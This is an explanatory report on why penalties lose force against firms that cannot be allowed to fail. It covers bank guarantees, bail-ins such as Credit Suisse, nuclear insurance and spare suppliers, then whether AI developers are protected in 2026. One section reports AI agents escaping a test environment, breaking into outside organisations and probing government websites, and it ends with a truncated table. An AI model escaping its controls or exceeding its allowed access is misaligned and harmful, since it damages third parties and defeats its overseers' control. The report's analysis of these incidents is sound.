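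Even if the gap between state and private firms is real, neither version of the study separates its two possible causes. Chinese state firms could borrow more easily, which is a soft budget constraint, and they had more power to bargain over pollution charges. Bargaining over charges is closer to a waived penalty, and a firm could benefit from it without ever needing a rescue.

### Banks that lost a guarantee

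Banks provide more direct evidence, because some governments have promised by law to rescue them. Germany's savings banks are small lenders owned by local governments, which had to guarantee the banks' debts until 2001. Private banks complained to the European Commission that this was illegal state aid, and in July 2001 Germany agreed to end the guarantee. Debts that the savings banks took on over the next four years were still guaranteed if they fell due by the end of 2015.

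Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, matched all 452 savings banks in the main German association with the accounts of 87,702 business customers from 1996 to 2006. They measured each borrower's safety with a Z-score, which combines five ratios from a company's accounts and is higher for companies less likely to fail. After the decision to remove the banks' public guarantees, the average borrower's score was 7.5 percent higher, the average loan was 17.2 percent smaller, and borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more interest. The banks had dropped some of their riskiest customers and become stricter with new ones.

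The change was larger at the banks that had been riskier beforehand, which had gained most from the guarantee. Investors also demanded higher interest on savings banks' bonds as soon as the decision became public. At other German banks, which never had the guarantee, borrowers became riskier over the same years, probably because of the recession of 2002 and 2003. The savings banks were therefore unlikely to be following a national trend. The biggest gap in the data is that Gropp and colleagues could link a borrower only to a group of 5 to 12 savings banks, not to the bank that made the loan. The journal version, *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-taking*, reports the same main result.

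Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, studied the same reform and the same kind of bank but found that savings banks took more risk after the guarantee ended. The savings banks' borrowing costs rose because the Landesbanken, larger regional banks owned by state governments and savings banks, had lost their own guarantee and passed on their higher costs, not because lenders had begun to watch the savings banks more closely. With lower expected profits, the savings banks had less to lose by taking risks.

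Körner and Schnabel's explanation is hard to reconcile with the findings of Gropp and colleagues. If it held, we would expect riskier lending where the regional Landesbank had suffered most, but they found safer borrowers in the regions where the Landesbank's credit rating fell furthest.

The evidence on the Landesbanken themselves points towards more risk. *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) compares eight of the eleven with other banks that lent to German companies. Before July 2001, the two groups did not differ significantly in the riskiness of their borrowers or the interest they charged. Afterwards, the Landesbanken lent to riskier companies and charged less interest. The shift was strongest at the banks whose credit ratings were likely to fall most. By 2006, seven Landesbanken sponsored 8.4 percent of the world market in asset-backed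 commercial paper, short-term debt that banks used to hold mortgages and similar assets off their balance sheets.

Fischer and colleagues think the four-year transition was to blame. From 2001 the Landesbanken knew that their profits would shrink after 2005, so they had less to protect. But the state still guaranteed anything lent to them before then, so lenders had no reason to demand more interest from a reckless bank. The banks borrowed heavily while they still had the guarantee and then had to find ways to invest the money. The Landesbanken were also large enough that lenders could expect the state to rescue them after 2005 even without a legal guarantee, which lenders could not expect for the small savings banks.

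Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, studied banks that applied for capital from the US Treasury during the financial crisis. The banks that got it went on to make riskier loans and buy riskier securities. Their capital ratios still improved, because most of the extra risk was in categories that the rules treated as equally safe, so regulators who watched the ratios would have thought the banks were becoming safer.

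The Treasury did not choose banks at random, so Duchin and Sosyura estimated the effect of a rescue using political connections that came from a bank's location and affected its chance of approval. This method works only if those connections did not influence lending in other ways. Politicians were also pressing rescued banks to lend more, so some of the new risk may have been a response to that pressure rather than a sign that the banks expected another rescue.

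### Making firms pay for their own damage

Evidence from outside banking is clearer when lawmakers or courts change how much of the damage a firm has to pay for. Texas requires oil and gas operators to plug their wells when production ends, but small operators could go bankrupt and leave the work to the state. In the early 2000s Texas made them buy a bond, a promise from an insurer or bank to pay for the plugging if the operator did not. The seller bears the loss, so it charges careless operators more or refuses to deal with them.

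Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that about one operator in twenty left the industry when the rule took effect, and that these operators had unusually poor environmental records. Larger companies took over most of their wells. The number of wells abandoned by bankrupt operators fell by more than half, and the small operators that stayed produced less and improved their environmental records. Large companies barely changed, which supports the idea that the rule mattered to firms that could not previously have paid.

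The results of Texas's bond rule are probably the best evidence that a firm takes more care when it has to pay for its own damage. But much of the improvement came from operators leaving, which was harmless because other companies wanted their wells. The rule would have been much harder to enforce against a company that nobody could replace, because if insurers had refused to cover it, the state would have had to choose between waiving the bond and losing the service.

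Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a change in the other direction, a 1998 US Supreme Court ruling that limited when a parent company must pay to clean up its subsidiary's pollution. The ruling made a difference only in parts of the country where appeals courts had previously held parents liable more easily. Subsidiaries there increased their toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent compared with those elsewhere. The increase seems to have come from lower spending on pollution control rather than higher production.

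Companies report these emissions themselves, so some of the rise could reflect changes in reporting. The ruling meant that parents would not have to pay, which is different from rescuing them, but it affects their calculation in the same way as a government promise to pay for the clean-up. The modest size of the change seems realistic, because the subsidiaries still faced inspectors, fines and claims against their own assets.

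### When money runs short

Other studies suggest that support can make firms safer, because firms that are short of money spend less on safety. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) compared 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Airlines with lower profits had more accidents and other dangerous incidents, and the link was clearest for smaller airlines. Bad management could produce the same pattern by causing both losses and accidents, even if money had no effect on safety.

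Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, dealt with this problem better by using American workplace injury records and looking for changes in a company's cash that its safety record could not have caused. Injury rates rose after unexpected drops in cash flow and fell when companies received extra cash. Companies with more debt also had higher injury rates. Cohn and Deryugina later found a similar link between low cash flow and pollution spills.

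These findings are consistent with the Texas study. The extra cash in Cohn and Wardlaw's data came from luck and not from a rescuer, so it gave managers no reason to expect help after an accident. The Texas rule increased what operators would lose after an accident without giving them any money. A rescue provides cash for maintenance, but it also gives owners reason to think that somebody may cover their next loss. Duchin and Sosyura measured the two effects together for banks and found more risk overall, but banks can add risk quickly by changing what they buy, while a chemical plant changes much more slowly. None of these studies followed industrial firms through a rescue to see whether they became safer.

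### Disasters and indispensable firms

The studies support a narrower claim than the famous cases suggest. Firms harmed people or the environment more when they could avoid inspectors or leave others to pay for the damage. American regulators fined publicly owned violators less often than privately owned ones. The direct tests of a rescue guarantee come from banking, and the German results point in opposite directions.

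None of this work measures disasters, because disasters are too rare. If one unprotected firm in 1,000 had a disaster each year and protection doubled the risk, researchers would need about 23,000 firm-years in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With 100 firms in each group, that would take 230 years. At those rates, a sample as large as Fisman and Wang's would contain one or two disasters.

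Researchers therefore use injuries, small spills and routine violations, which may be a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel led by James Baker, a former American secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its refineries were safe from fires and explosions. Handrails and hard hats prevent ordinary injuries but don't stop a corroded pipe from failing. The theory of limited losses predicts that managers who expect a rescue will neglect mainly the rare dangers. If so, injury data could miss the problem entirely.

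None of these studies compared indispensable firms with replaceable ones either. Researchers could do so without waiting for a disaster. Some American hospitals are the only one for many miles and others have competitors nearby, but regulators inspect both kinds under the same rules. If the only hospital in an area received smaller or later penalties for the same violation, that would be much better evidence of protection than a gap between public and private owners. Power plants would allow a similar test, because each plant is harder to do without when the grid has little spare capacity.

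## Ways to make penalties hold when a firm must keep operating

A higher fine changes little if the regulator would still have to waive it to keep the water or electricity flowing. A remedy has to make the penalty less harmful to the public, collect it earlier, or let someone else decide whether to waive it. Governments have tried all three, mainly with banks, utilities and nuclear plants.

### Separating the service from its owners

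The threat of a fine that would bankrupt a company is credible only if the company's work can continue under other owners. Resolution is a legal procedure that keeps a failing firm's essential services running while its owners and some creditors take the losses. The G20 governments endorsed an international standard for resolution in 2011, and regulators later required the largest banks to issue enough bonds to absorb large losses.

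Suppose a bank has assets of 100 billion. It owes 80 billion to depositors and other ordinary creditors and 14 billion to holders of loss-absorbing bonds, which leaves 6 billion for shareholders. It then loses 8 billion.

1. The resolution authority takes control, usually over a weekend, and values the remaining assets at 92 billion.
2. It cancels the shares, which absorbs 6 billion of the loss.
3. It writes off 2 billion of the bonds to absorb the rest and turns the other 12 billion into new shares. Regulators call this a bail-in.
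4. It can replace the managers and try to recover money from those responsible.
5. The bank reopens on Monday with 12 billion of capital and the former bondholders as its owners. The central bank lends it cash in case customers keep withdrawing.

When bondholders absorb a bank's losses, depositors lose nothing and the state doesn't have to cover them. Investors who know they could lose their money should also charge a reckless bank more to borrow. But the government must be willing to impose losses on bondholders during a panic.

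Customers of Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, withdrew up to 15 billion francs a day in October 2022, and a second run began on 15 March 2023. *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, found that the Swiss regulator, FINMA, had a resolution plan ready on Sunday 19 March. The plan would have cancelled the shares, turned more than 50 billion francs of debt into capital and brought in new managers. Credit Suisse would then have reopened with core capital of about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, roughly three times its ratio at the end of 2022.

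The government arranged a sale to UBS, the largest Swiss bank, instead. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs, about 40 percent of their stake's market value two days earlier. Holders of the bail-in bonds lost nothing. The state promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS had borne the first 5 billion, and the central bank offered two credit lines of up to 100 billion each. An emergency decree denied both banks' shareholders a vote on the merger. By August 2023 the banks had repaid the state-backed loans and UBS had given up the guarantee, so the promises cost taxpayers nothing.

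Swiss authorities feared that a bail-in of Credit Suisse so soon after several American bank failures would spread panic. That fear is open to dispute, because the 13 large investors the FSB interviewed had expected a resolution and thought the bank's troubles were specific to it. The authorities also doubted that customers would trust Credit Suisse as an independent bank, however much capital it had. This concern is harder to dismiss, because a bank with plenty of capital can still run out of cash. A bail-in was also legally difficult because turning bonds held by Americans into shares counts as a sale under US securities law, and staff at the American regulator doubted that a bank could prepare the necessary disclosures over a weekend.

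The FSB, which wrote the framework, judged it sound because it had given Switzerland a workable alternative. That judgment is generous, because investors in the next failing bank have now seen a government decide not to use a finished plan. The plan may still have strengthened the government's position in talks with UBS.

The only investors who lost everything were holders of Credit Suisse's "additional tier 1" bonds, which had a face value of about 16 billion francs. Bondholders normally lose money only after shareholders do, and about 3,600 investors challenged the write-off. In October 2025 a Swiss court found that the write-off lacked a sufficient legal basis, according to Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*. FINMA and UBS appealed, and the bonds remain worthless until the Federal Supreme Court decides. SRF's *Credit-Suisse-Notübernahme* reports that a New York appeals court dismissed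 a related claim in July 2026 because Switzerland had acted as a regulator and so was immune. The Swiss Supreme Court has separately upheld the government's use of emergency powers, according to Feller and Frey (2026), in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*.

The merger also left Switzerland with one big bank and no domestic rival large enough to buy it. In November 2026 FINMA approved UBS's recovery plan and judged a bail-in workable, but only with extensive cash support from the state, according to AWP's *Finma genehmigt Stabilisierungsplan der UBS* (2026). FINMA also wants clear legal powers to order the sale of all or part of the bank, so that it has options other than a bail-in, which Switzerland rejected in 2023.

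The Swiss parliament is considering making UBS hold more capital against its foreign subsidiaries. Suppose the parent values a subsidiary at 10 billion and holds 4.5 billion of core capital against it. If it has to sell the subsidiary for 5 billion in a crisis, the loss exceeds that capital and weakens the parent. With 9 billion of core capital, the parent could absorb the loss. Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate votes for 90% CET1 capital backing for UBS* reported that the upper house voted 29 to 16 for a 90 percent requirement in September. A lower-house committee agreed in November. UBS says the requirement would harm its competitiveness, according to Hirt (2026) in *Finanzmarktaufsicht*. The bank puts the extra capital at 16 billion dollars, and the lower house is due to debate the rule on 16 December, according to UA.News' *Swiss regulator approves UBS crisis plan*.

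British law applies a similar idea to utilities through special administration, the court procedure that Thames Water's lenders feared. An ordinary administrator works mainly for the creditors, but a special administrator must put the service first, and creditors cannot seize the assets during the procedure. Utilities do not have to issue bail-in bonds, so the administrator often needs public money.

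The procedure has kept services going. Trains kept running after Railtrack, which owned Britain's railway tracks, entered a version of it in October 2001. A new non-profit company, Network Rail, took over a year later. But the government put £300 million into the deal, and shareholders received about £2.50 a share, not far below the last market price of £2.80. The energy supplier Bulb, which had about 1.5 million customers, entered special administration in November 2021. The state lent it money until a rival, Octopus, bought the business a year later, and Octopus had repaid about £3 billion by 2024. The procedure is weaker when the government cannot choose when to use it, as when Thames Water's creditors lent the company just enough to keep it solvent.

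### Collecting before the accident

An accident can do more harm than a firm's owners and lenders can pay for, so the state can make the firm put up money in advance, as a bond. The threat of losing this money is believable because the firm no longer controls it. Texas's bonds for oil wells improved operators' behaviour, but many bonds are too small. On federal land, the minimum bond for a single oil or gas lease stayed at $10,000 from 1960 until 2024. In 2019 Congress's audit office found that bonds averaged about $2,100 a well, while cleaning up a well cost at least $20,000.

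Mandatory insurance turns an uncertain future loss into a yearly bill, and it gives the insurer a reason to inspect. American commercial nuclear power has the most elaborate scheme, which the Price-Anderson Act requires. It has two layers:

- Each site buys $500 million of liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies.
- If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country pays a share, up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With 95 reactors, the two layers together provide about $16 billion.

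Congress has promised only to consider what to do about damage above the amount the American nuclear liability pool could pay. TEPCO's compensation bill of 13.67 trillion yen, about $90 billion at 150 yen to the dollar, is more than five times that amount.

The second layer does little to deter the operator that causes the accident. Suppose an accident does 10 billion dollars of harm. ANI pays 500 million and each of the 95 reactors owes 100 million, including the one that failed. A measure that cut the yearly chance of the accident from 2 percent to 1 percent would save that reactor's owner only 1 million a year in expected shared payments, and would save the other operators 94 million between them. The owner would also lose its plant, but insurance would cover part of that loss.

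The operators therefore have good reason to watch one another. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) presents the scheme as a model for insuring AI developers and describes who monitors the plants. ANI sends its own engineers to inspect them. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own, covers damage to the plants and requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The utilities founded INPO after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and it inspects plants and shares good practice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees the plants separately and can close them.

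Trout cites a case in which INPO forced out Philadelphia Electric's two top executives by showing the company's board and the federal regulator the warnings the company had ignored. The regulator had already closed the company's Peach Bottom plant in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping in the control room, so the company had lost its income from the plant when INPO pressed for the change. That makes it hard to say what the industry's own supervision would achieve without a regulator behind it. Trout presents insurance as a complement to regulation and concedes that insurers' usual tools, such as higher premiums for riskier firms, do not produce enough care by themselves.

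An insurer's strongest threat is to withdraw cover, but a government may protect an indispensable industry from that threat. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers gave airlines seven days' notice that they would cancel most cover for damage to third parties from war and terrorism. Airlines could not fly without it, so the American and British governments provided it. The American programme was meant to be temporary but lasted until 2014.

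### Penalising people

A bank or power station can usually carry on without its chief executive, so dismissing or fining that person doesn't interrupt the service. But proving who was responsible is difficult. HBOS, a British bank, needed a rescue of more than £20 billion in 2008, and regulators fined only one of its executives, Peter Cummings, over its collapse.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in March 2016, is meant to establish in advance who is responsible for what. A bank needs a regulator's approval for each senior manager and must write down what that person is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps but dropped the requirement before the regime began. A separate criminal offence covers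 reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail and carries up to seven years in prison, but no one has been tried for it.

Regulators have seldom used these powers. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. He was later banned from senior financial jobs and fined £1.1 million, but for misleading the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In 2023 regulators fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. TSB itself paid nearly £49 million, and the regulators announced no penalty for its chief executive.

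The record may be short because managers became more careful, or because cases remain hard to prove. Nearly all the firms that answered a 2020 Bank of England survey said the regime had improved behaviour, though they were answering their own supervisor. In July 2025 the government proposed to halve the regime's burden on firms, which suggests it was surer of the regime's costs than of its benefits.

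Withholding pay is simpler, because the authority doesn't have to prove individual fault. As part of the Credit Suisse rescue, the Swiss finance ministry cancelled outstanding bonuses for the executive board and cut them by 50 percent one level down and 25 percent two levels down. Former staff won in a lower court, but the Federal Supreme Court ruled against them in September 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*. UBS had ended the state aid by then, but the judges said that only deferring the bonuses would create "perverse incentives". The order did not cover bonuses already paid, so executives kept those they had collected during the years of decline. To reach such bonuses, a rule would have to hold pay back for as long as the risks take to appear.

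### Keeping a substitute

Regulators and customers find it easier to refuse a firm's unsafe work if another firm can do the job. In 2014 NASA hired two companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, paying Boeing up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX up to $2.6 billion. In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule arrived at the station with helium leaks and faulty thrusters. Boeing maintained that it could bring its two astronauts home safely, but NASA sent the capsule back empty and returned the astronauts in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. Boeing had agreed to a fixed price and by then had lost more than $2 billion on the programme.

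Ten years earlier, NASA had paid billions to have this choice, even though a single supplier would have looked cheaper. Buyers often stop maintaining an alternative when nothing is going wrong. Four companies made nearly all American infant formula when Abbott shut its factory in Sturgis, Michigan, in February 2022, after regulators found dangerous bacteria there. The factory made about a fifth of the country's supply, and shelves emptied. The government then loosened its import rules and used military aircraft to bring in formula from Europe. In May it agreed terms with Abbott for reopening. Foreign formula could have served as a substitute, but American rules had kept most of it out, and regulators had to negotiate during a shortage.

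A stockpile can cover a stoppage for a while if the product can be stored, as the stockpile of American warheads did when Rocky Flats closed. Electricity and sewage treatment need spare capacity instead. The reserve must not share the fault that caused the stoppage. A second supplier does not help if it uses the same defective valve as the first, and France's standardised reactors carry the same risk.

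### Penalties that stop only part of a firm

Even if nobody can replace a whole firm, a regulator may still be able to close one plant, stop sales of one product or limit the firm's growth. The FAA capped production of the 737 MAX, and the Federal Reserve capped the size of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. Customers kept their accounts, but shareholders lost the profit from expansion.

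The cap lasted until June 2025. It became more expensive every year as rivals grew, and the bank could end it only by fixing its controls. A fine costs the same whether or not the company improves. However, a ban on growth does little to a company that isn't trying to grow, and it doesn't remove existing dangers.

Whether a firm can stop one part and keep the rest running depends on decisions made long before the violation. Switzerland now asks UBS to prepare for separating its businesses, which would help in a rescue and could also let regulators shut one of them. A utility with two medium-sized treatment works that can take each other's flow is easier to discipline than one with a single large works, though it probably costs more to run. Regulators could ask for this layout when they approve a plant, since rebuilding later is rarely affordable.

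### Giving the decision to an outsider

Before the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced it in 2012, is not responsible for electricity supply. In November 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because there might be an active fault beneath it. This was its first refusal under the post-accident rules. The reactor was already idle, as Kashiwazaki-Kariwa was during its ban, so the decision did not cut off anyone's power.

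A Japanese court went further in March 2016 and ordered Kansai Electric to stop a running reactor at its Takahama plant. The residents who sued did not have to wait for an accident. A higher court lifted the order a year later. Judges are not responsible for the electricity supply, so their threat to stop a reactor is believable, but they also know less about reactors than the regulator, which had approved the plant.

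An outside agency that isn't harmed by shutdowns may order too many. Power cuts can kill people, but an agency blamed only for accidents has little reason to consider that risk. Governments can also take the decision back. Switzerland's emergency decree set aside shareholders' votes on the Credit Suisse rescue in a single weekend, and its courts were still reviewing the rescue more than three years later. Agencies seem to stay independent longest when governments can accept their decisions, so independence depends on spare capacity and on plants that can be shut down in parts.

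| Remedy | Weakness it addresses | Where it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution or special administration | Bankrupting the owners would stop the service | The government fears a panic, or creditors delay the trigger |
| Bonds and mandatory insurance | The firm cannot pay for the harm it might cause | The amount is too small, or the state takes over the insurer's role |
| Dismissal, withheld pay and personal duties | Managers don't bear the firm's losses | Fault is hard to prove, or the managers have already been paid |
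| Second supplier, stockpile or spare capacity | The public cannot do without the output | Buyers let the reserve lapse, or it shares the same fault |
| Stopping one plant, product or line of growth | Closing the whole firm is too drastic to threaten | The firm has no part that others can spare |
| Independent regulator or court | The authority that punishes also needs the output | The government overrides it, or it lacks information |

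## Whether AI companies are protected today

No government has yet had to decide whether to let a leading AI company fail. The best evidence of what a government would do is what officials and executives have said about rescues, and how authorities responded in 2026 when AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. Most of this evidence concerns two American developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude).

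### The backstop remark

By January 2026, OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly on computing power, while its revenue was running at $20 billion a year. On 5 November 2025 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for the financing of AI chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly", according to a letter Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) sent to the company.

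A government guarantee would be worth a great deal to the borrower even if the government never had to pay. Suppose lenders charge 9 percent on a loan of 100 billion dollars for data centres and would charge 5 percent if the government guaranteed it. The guarantee would save the borrower 4 billion dollars a year, and taxpayers would take the risk that the chips lose their value before the borrower repays the loan.

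The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, said there would be no federal bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Unnamed officials said the idea was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

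Sacks's reason is more convincing than his promise, because a government has little need to rescue a company whose rivals can serve its customers. But later that month he wrote that AI investment accounted for half the growth in American output and that a reversal would risk a recession. His first statement was about one company and his second about the whole industry, so a government that believed both could let one developer fail but would find it hard to let several fail at once.

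Altman said on a podcast that the government would end up as the insurer of last resort for AI. He later explained that he meant catastrophes, such as a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and not his company's debts. Only a government could deal with a disaster of that size, but this also creates moral hazard if developers do not expect to pay for the damage.

In January 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, when the company would seek or accept public money, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026). She noted that he had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres but not federal loans and guarantees for the industry, which would also help OpenAI. In October 2025 the company had asked the administration to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres.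 It had also suggested grants, loans or guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of electrical grid parts. Warren asked Altman to reply by 13 February. The White House had not replied to a letter she sent it in November.

A tax credit lowers the cost of building for healthy and failing companies alike, so it would not be a rescue of OpenAI. It is closer to the strategic subsidies that Vahabi thought Kornai had neglected. So is a bill to speed up permitting, which the Senate approved in November 2026. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call the bill a "covert bailout", a term the law professor Cheryl Block used for help given through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. They concede that the bill does not explicitly make taxpayers pay. Their label seems too strong for a bill that would help companies nowhere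 near failure.

Progressive Democrats in the House drafted a resolution to rule out a bailout in advance. It says Congress must refuse extra money or exceptional regulatory support to companies that collapse because of their exposure to AI. They had not introduced it by late October, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. Even if Congress adopted the resolution, it could still vote for a rescue later, so lenders would have little reason to change their expectations.

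### Public stakes in AI companies

A government that owned part of an AI company would have another reason to keep it from failing. In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. One proposal was for OpenAI to donate shares to a public wealth fund (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). According to reports in July, Altman had discussed giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI and wanted other leading developers to contribute as much. When *Time* asked Trump that autumn about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

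The government's equity stakes are mostly in chips, minerals and quantum computing. By late October 2026 it had announced 43 deals worth about $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. In the largest chip deal, it bought 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion in 2025, a stake worth about $41 billion by late October 2026.

Altman's idea was not a request for a rescue, because donating shares to the government would bring OpenAI no cash. A 5 percent stake would barely weaken the government's incentive to fine the company, because other shareholders would bear 95 percent of any fine. The government would lose more from a lasting restriction. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion and a ban on its best product halved that, the government would lose $25 billion on its stake and collect nothing. If every leading developer donated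 the same share, the government would have little financial reason to care which of them lost customers to another, but it would lose from any rule that held them all back.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compared a government that owns stakes in companies to a referee with a stake in the teams, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. But the government can also protect a company's managers without owning any of it. In November 2026 the board of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after he had left over alleged misconduct. The board reportedly acted under intense lobbying from the White House, according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'*. Dismissal is usually a credible penalty, but Trump argued that keeping Huang was essential to America's lead over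 China.

Trump also said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia, but he told CNBC that he worried about legal problems, such as accusations of insider trading.

### Replaceable one at a time

Governments have so far avoided depending on one developer. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI quickly agreed to supply the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the government in court.

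That dispute is the clearest test so far of whether the government can do without a particular developer, although it was not about a safety lapse. Officials evidently thought it could, but they gave the Pentagon six months to switch because it already used Claude on classified networks. Ordinary customers could probably switch faster, and their alternatives are getting cheaper. The investor Steve Eisman says freely downloadable models cost a tenth as much as the leading ones and are good enough for many purposes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Steve Eisman Warns OpenAI Is Now So Important*.

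Eisman, who was not predicting a bankruptcy, nevertheless thinks that if OpenAI went bankrupt tomorrow, the United States would go into recession immediately. He is concerned about the companies that have spent money because OpenAI promised to be their customer. Warren's letter lists OpenAI's commitments of $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft for computing power, and nearly $100 billion that OpenAI's partners had borrowed. If OpenAI failed, ChatGPT users could switch to a rival the same day, but Oracle would have to find another tenant for its data centres. It could do so if other developers were still short of computing power, but if they were all cutting back, the data centres would stand empty and the government would face the "too many to fail" problem that economists have described for banks.

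Lenders do not seem to be counting on a rescue. CoreWeave, which runs data centres for OpenAI, has about $50 billion of debt. In November 2026, insurance against its default cost 1,314 basis points, or about 13 percent of the insured amount a year, according to Reuters figures quoted in Horowitz's opinion piece against bailouts, *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*. If lenders expected to recover 40 percent after a default, that price would imply roughly a one-in-five chance of default each year. As with Boeing's bonds in 2020, the price could still reflect some hope of a rescue. CoreWeave is also a supplier, and its failure might worry a government less than OpenAI's would.

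Shareholders can see that they might lose money too. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and they fell by more than 20 percent the next day, according to Common Dreams' *'Not One Dollar'*.

### What followed the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. (An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision.) Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. More cases followed, including OpenAI agents that probed American government websites. Companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

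The companies themselves stopped some of their work. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models in September and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also dropped a release planned for October.

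These pauses probably cost more than any fine the companies faced, and they reduced the danger directly, as a shutdown order would. But a company that stops voluntarily decides when to start again, whereas TEPCO could not move fuel at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa until a regulator was satisfied.

Authorities began with investigations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was examining the industry (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). In October it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about the incidents, their safeguards and their marketing. It also reportedly planned to seek testimony from their top executives (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The same week, eight state attorneys general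 sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wanted lawsuits, rather than new rules, to keep AI safe, but that experts doubted whether American law covers agents that act on their own. The federal law against hacking, for example, punishes intentional access, and a company may not have intended what its agent did.

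### Relief for victims or for developers?

In October Trump's AI task force warned developers of unspecified consequences if they did not report and fix security incidents. On 12 November it took a softer line and urged agencies to ease liability for cybersecurity incidents for at least 12 months. Reports differ on who would benefit. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a think tank's newsletter, and Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* both describe relief for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks and report them in good faith. Bloomberg's account, which the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk relayed, presents the relief as a way to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer say it shields AI developers from damages over hacks like the one on Hugging Face.

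The first reading is better supported. Under it, Hugging Face would qualify as a victim and OpenAI would not. The claim about damages is doubtful, because advice to regulators would not stop a victim from suing. But a developer whose own systems were attacked could also qualify as a victim, and when a company's agents escape its controls, it is unclear whether the company is a victim or a culprit.

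A promise of leniency could still be useful if it led companies to report sooner. EDF's reports of cracked pipes helped the French regulator, which could also order reactors to stop. The American agencies would give up some enforcement without a comparable power to order a halt.

### Penalties available in law

The European Union has the strongest penalties on paper. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models for breaking the EU's AI Act. It can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model. American penalties are smaller or take longer to impose.

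| Authority | What it can impose | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
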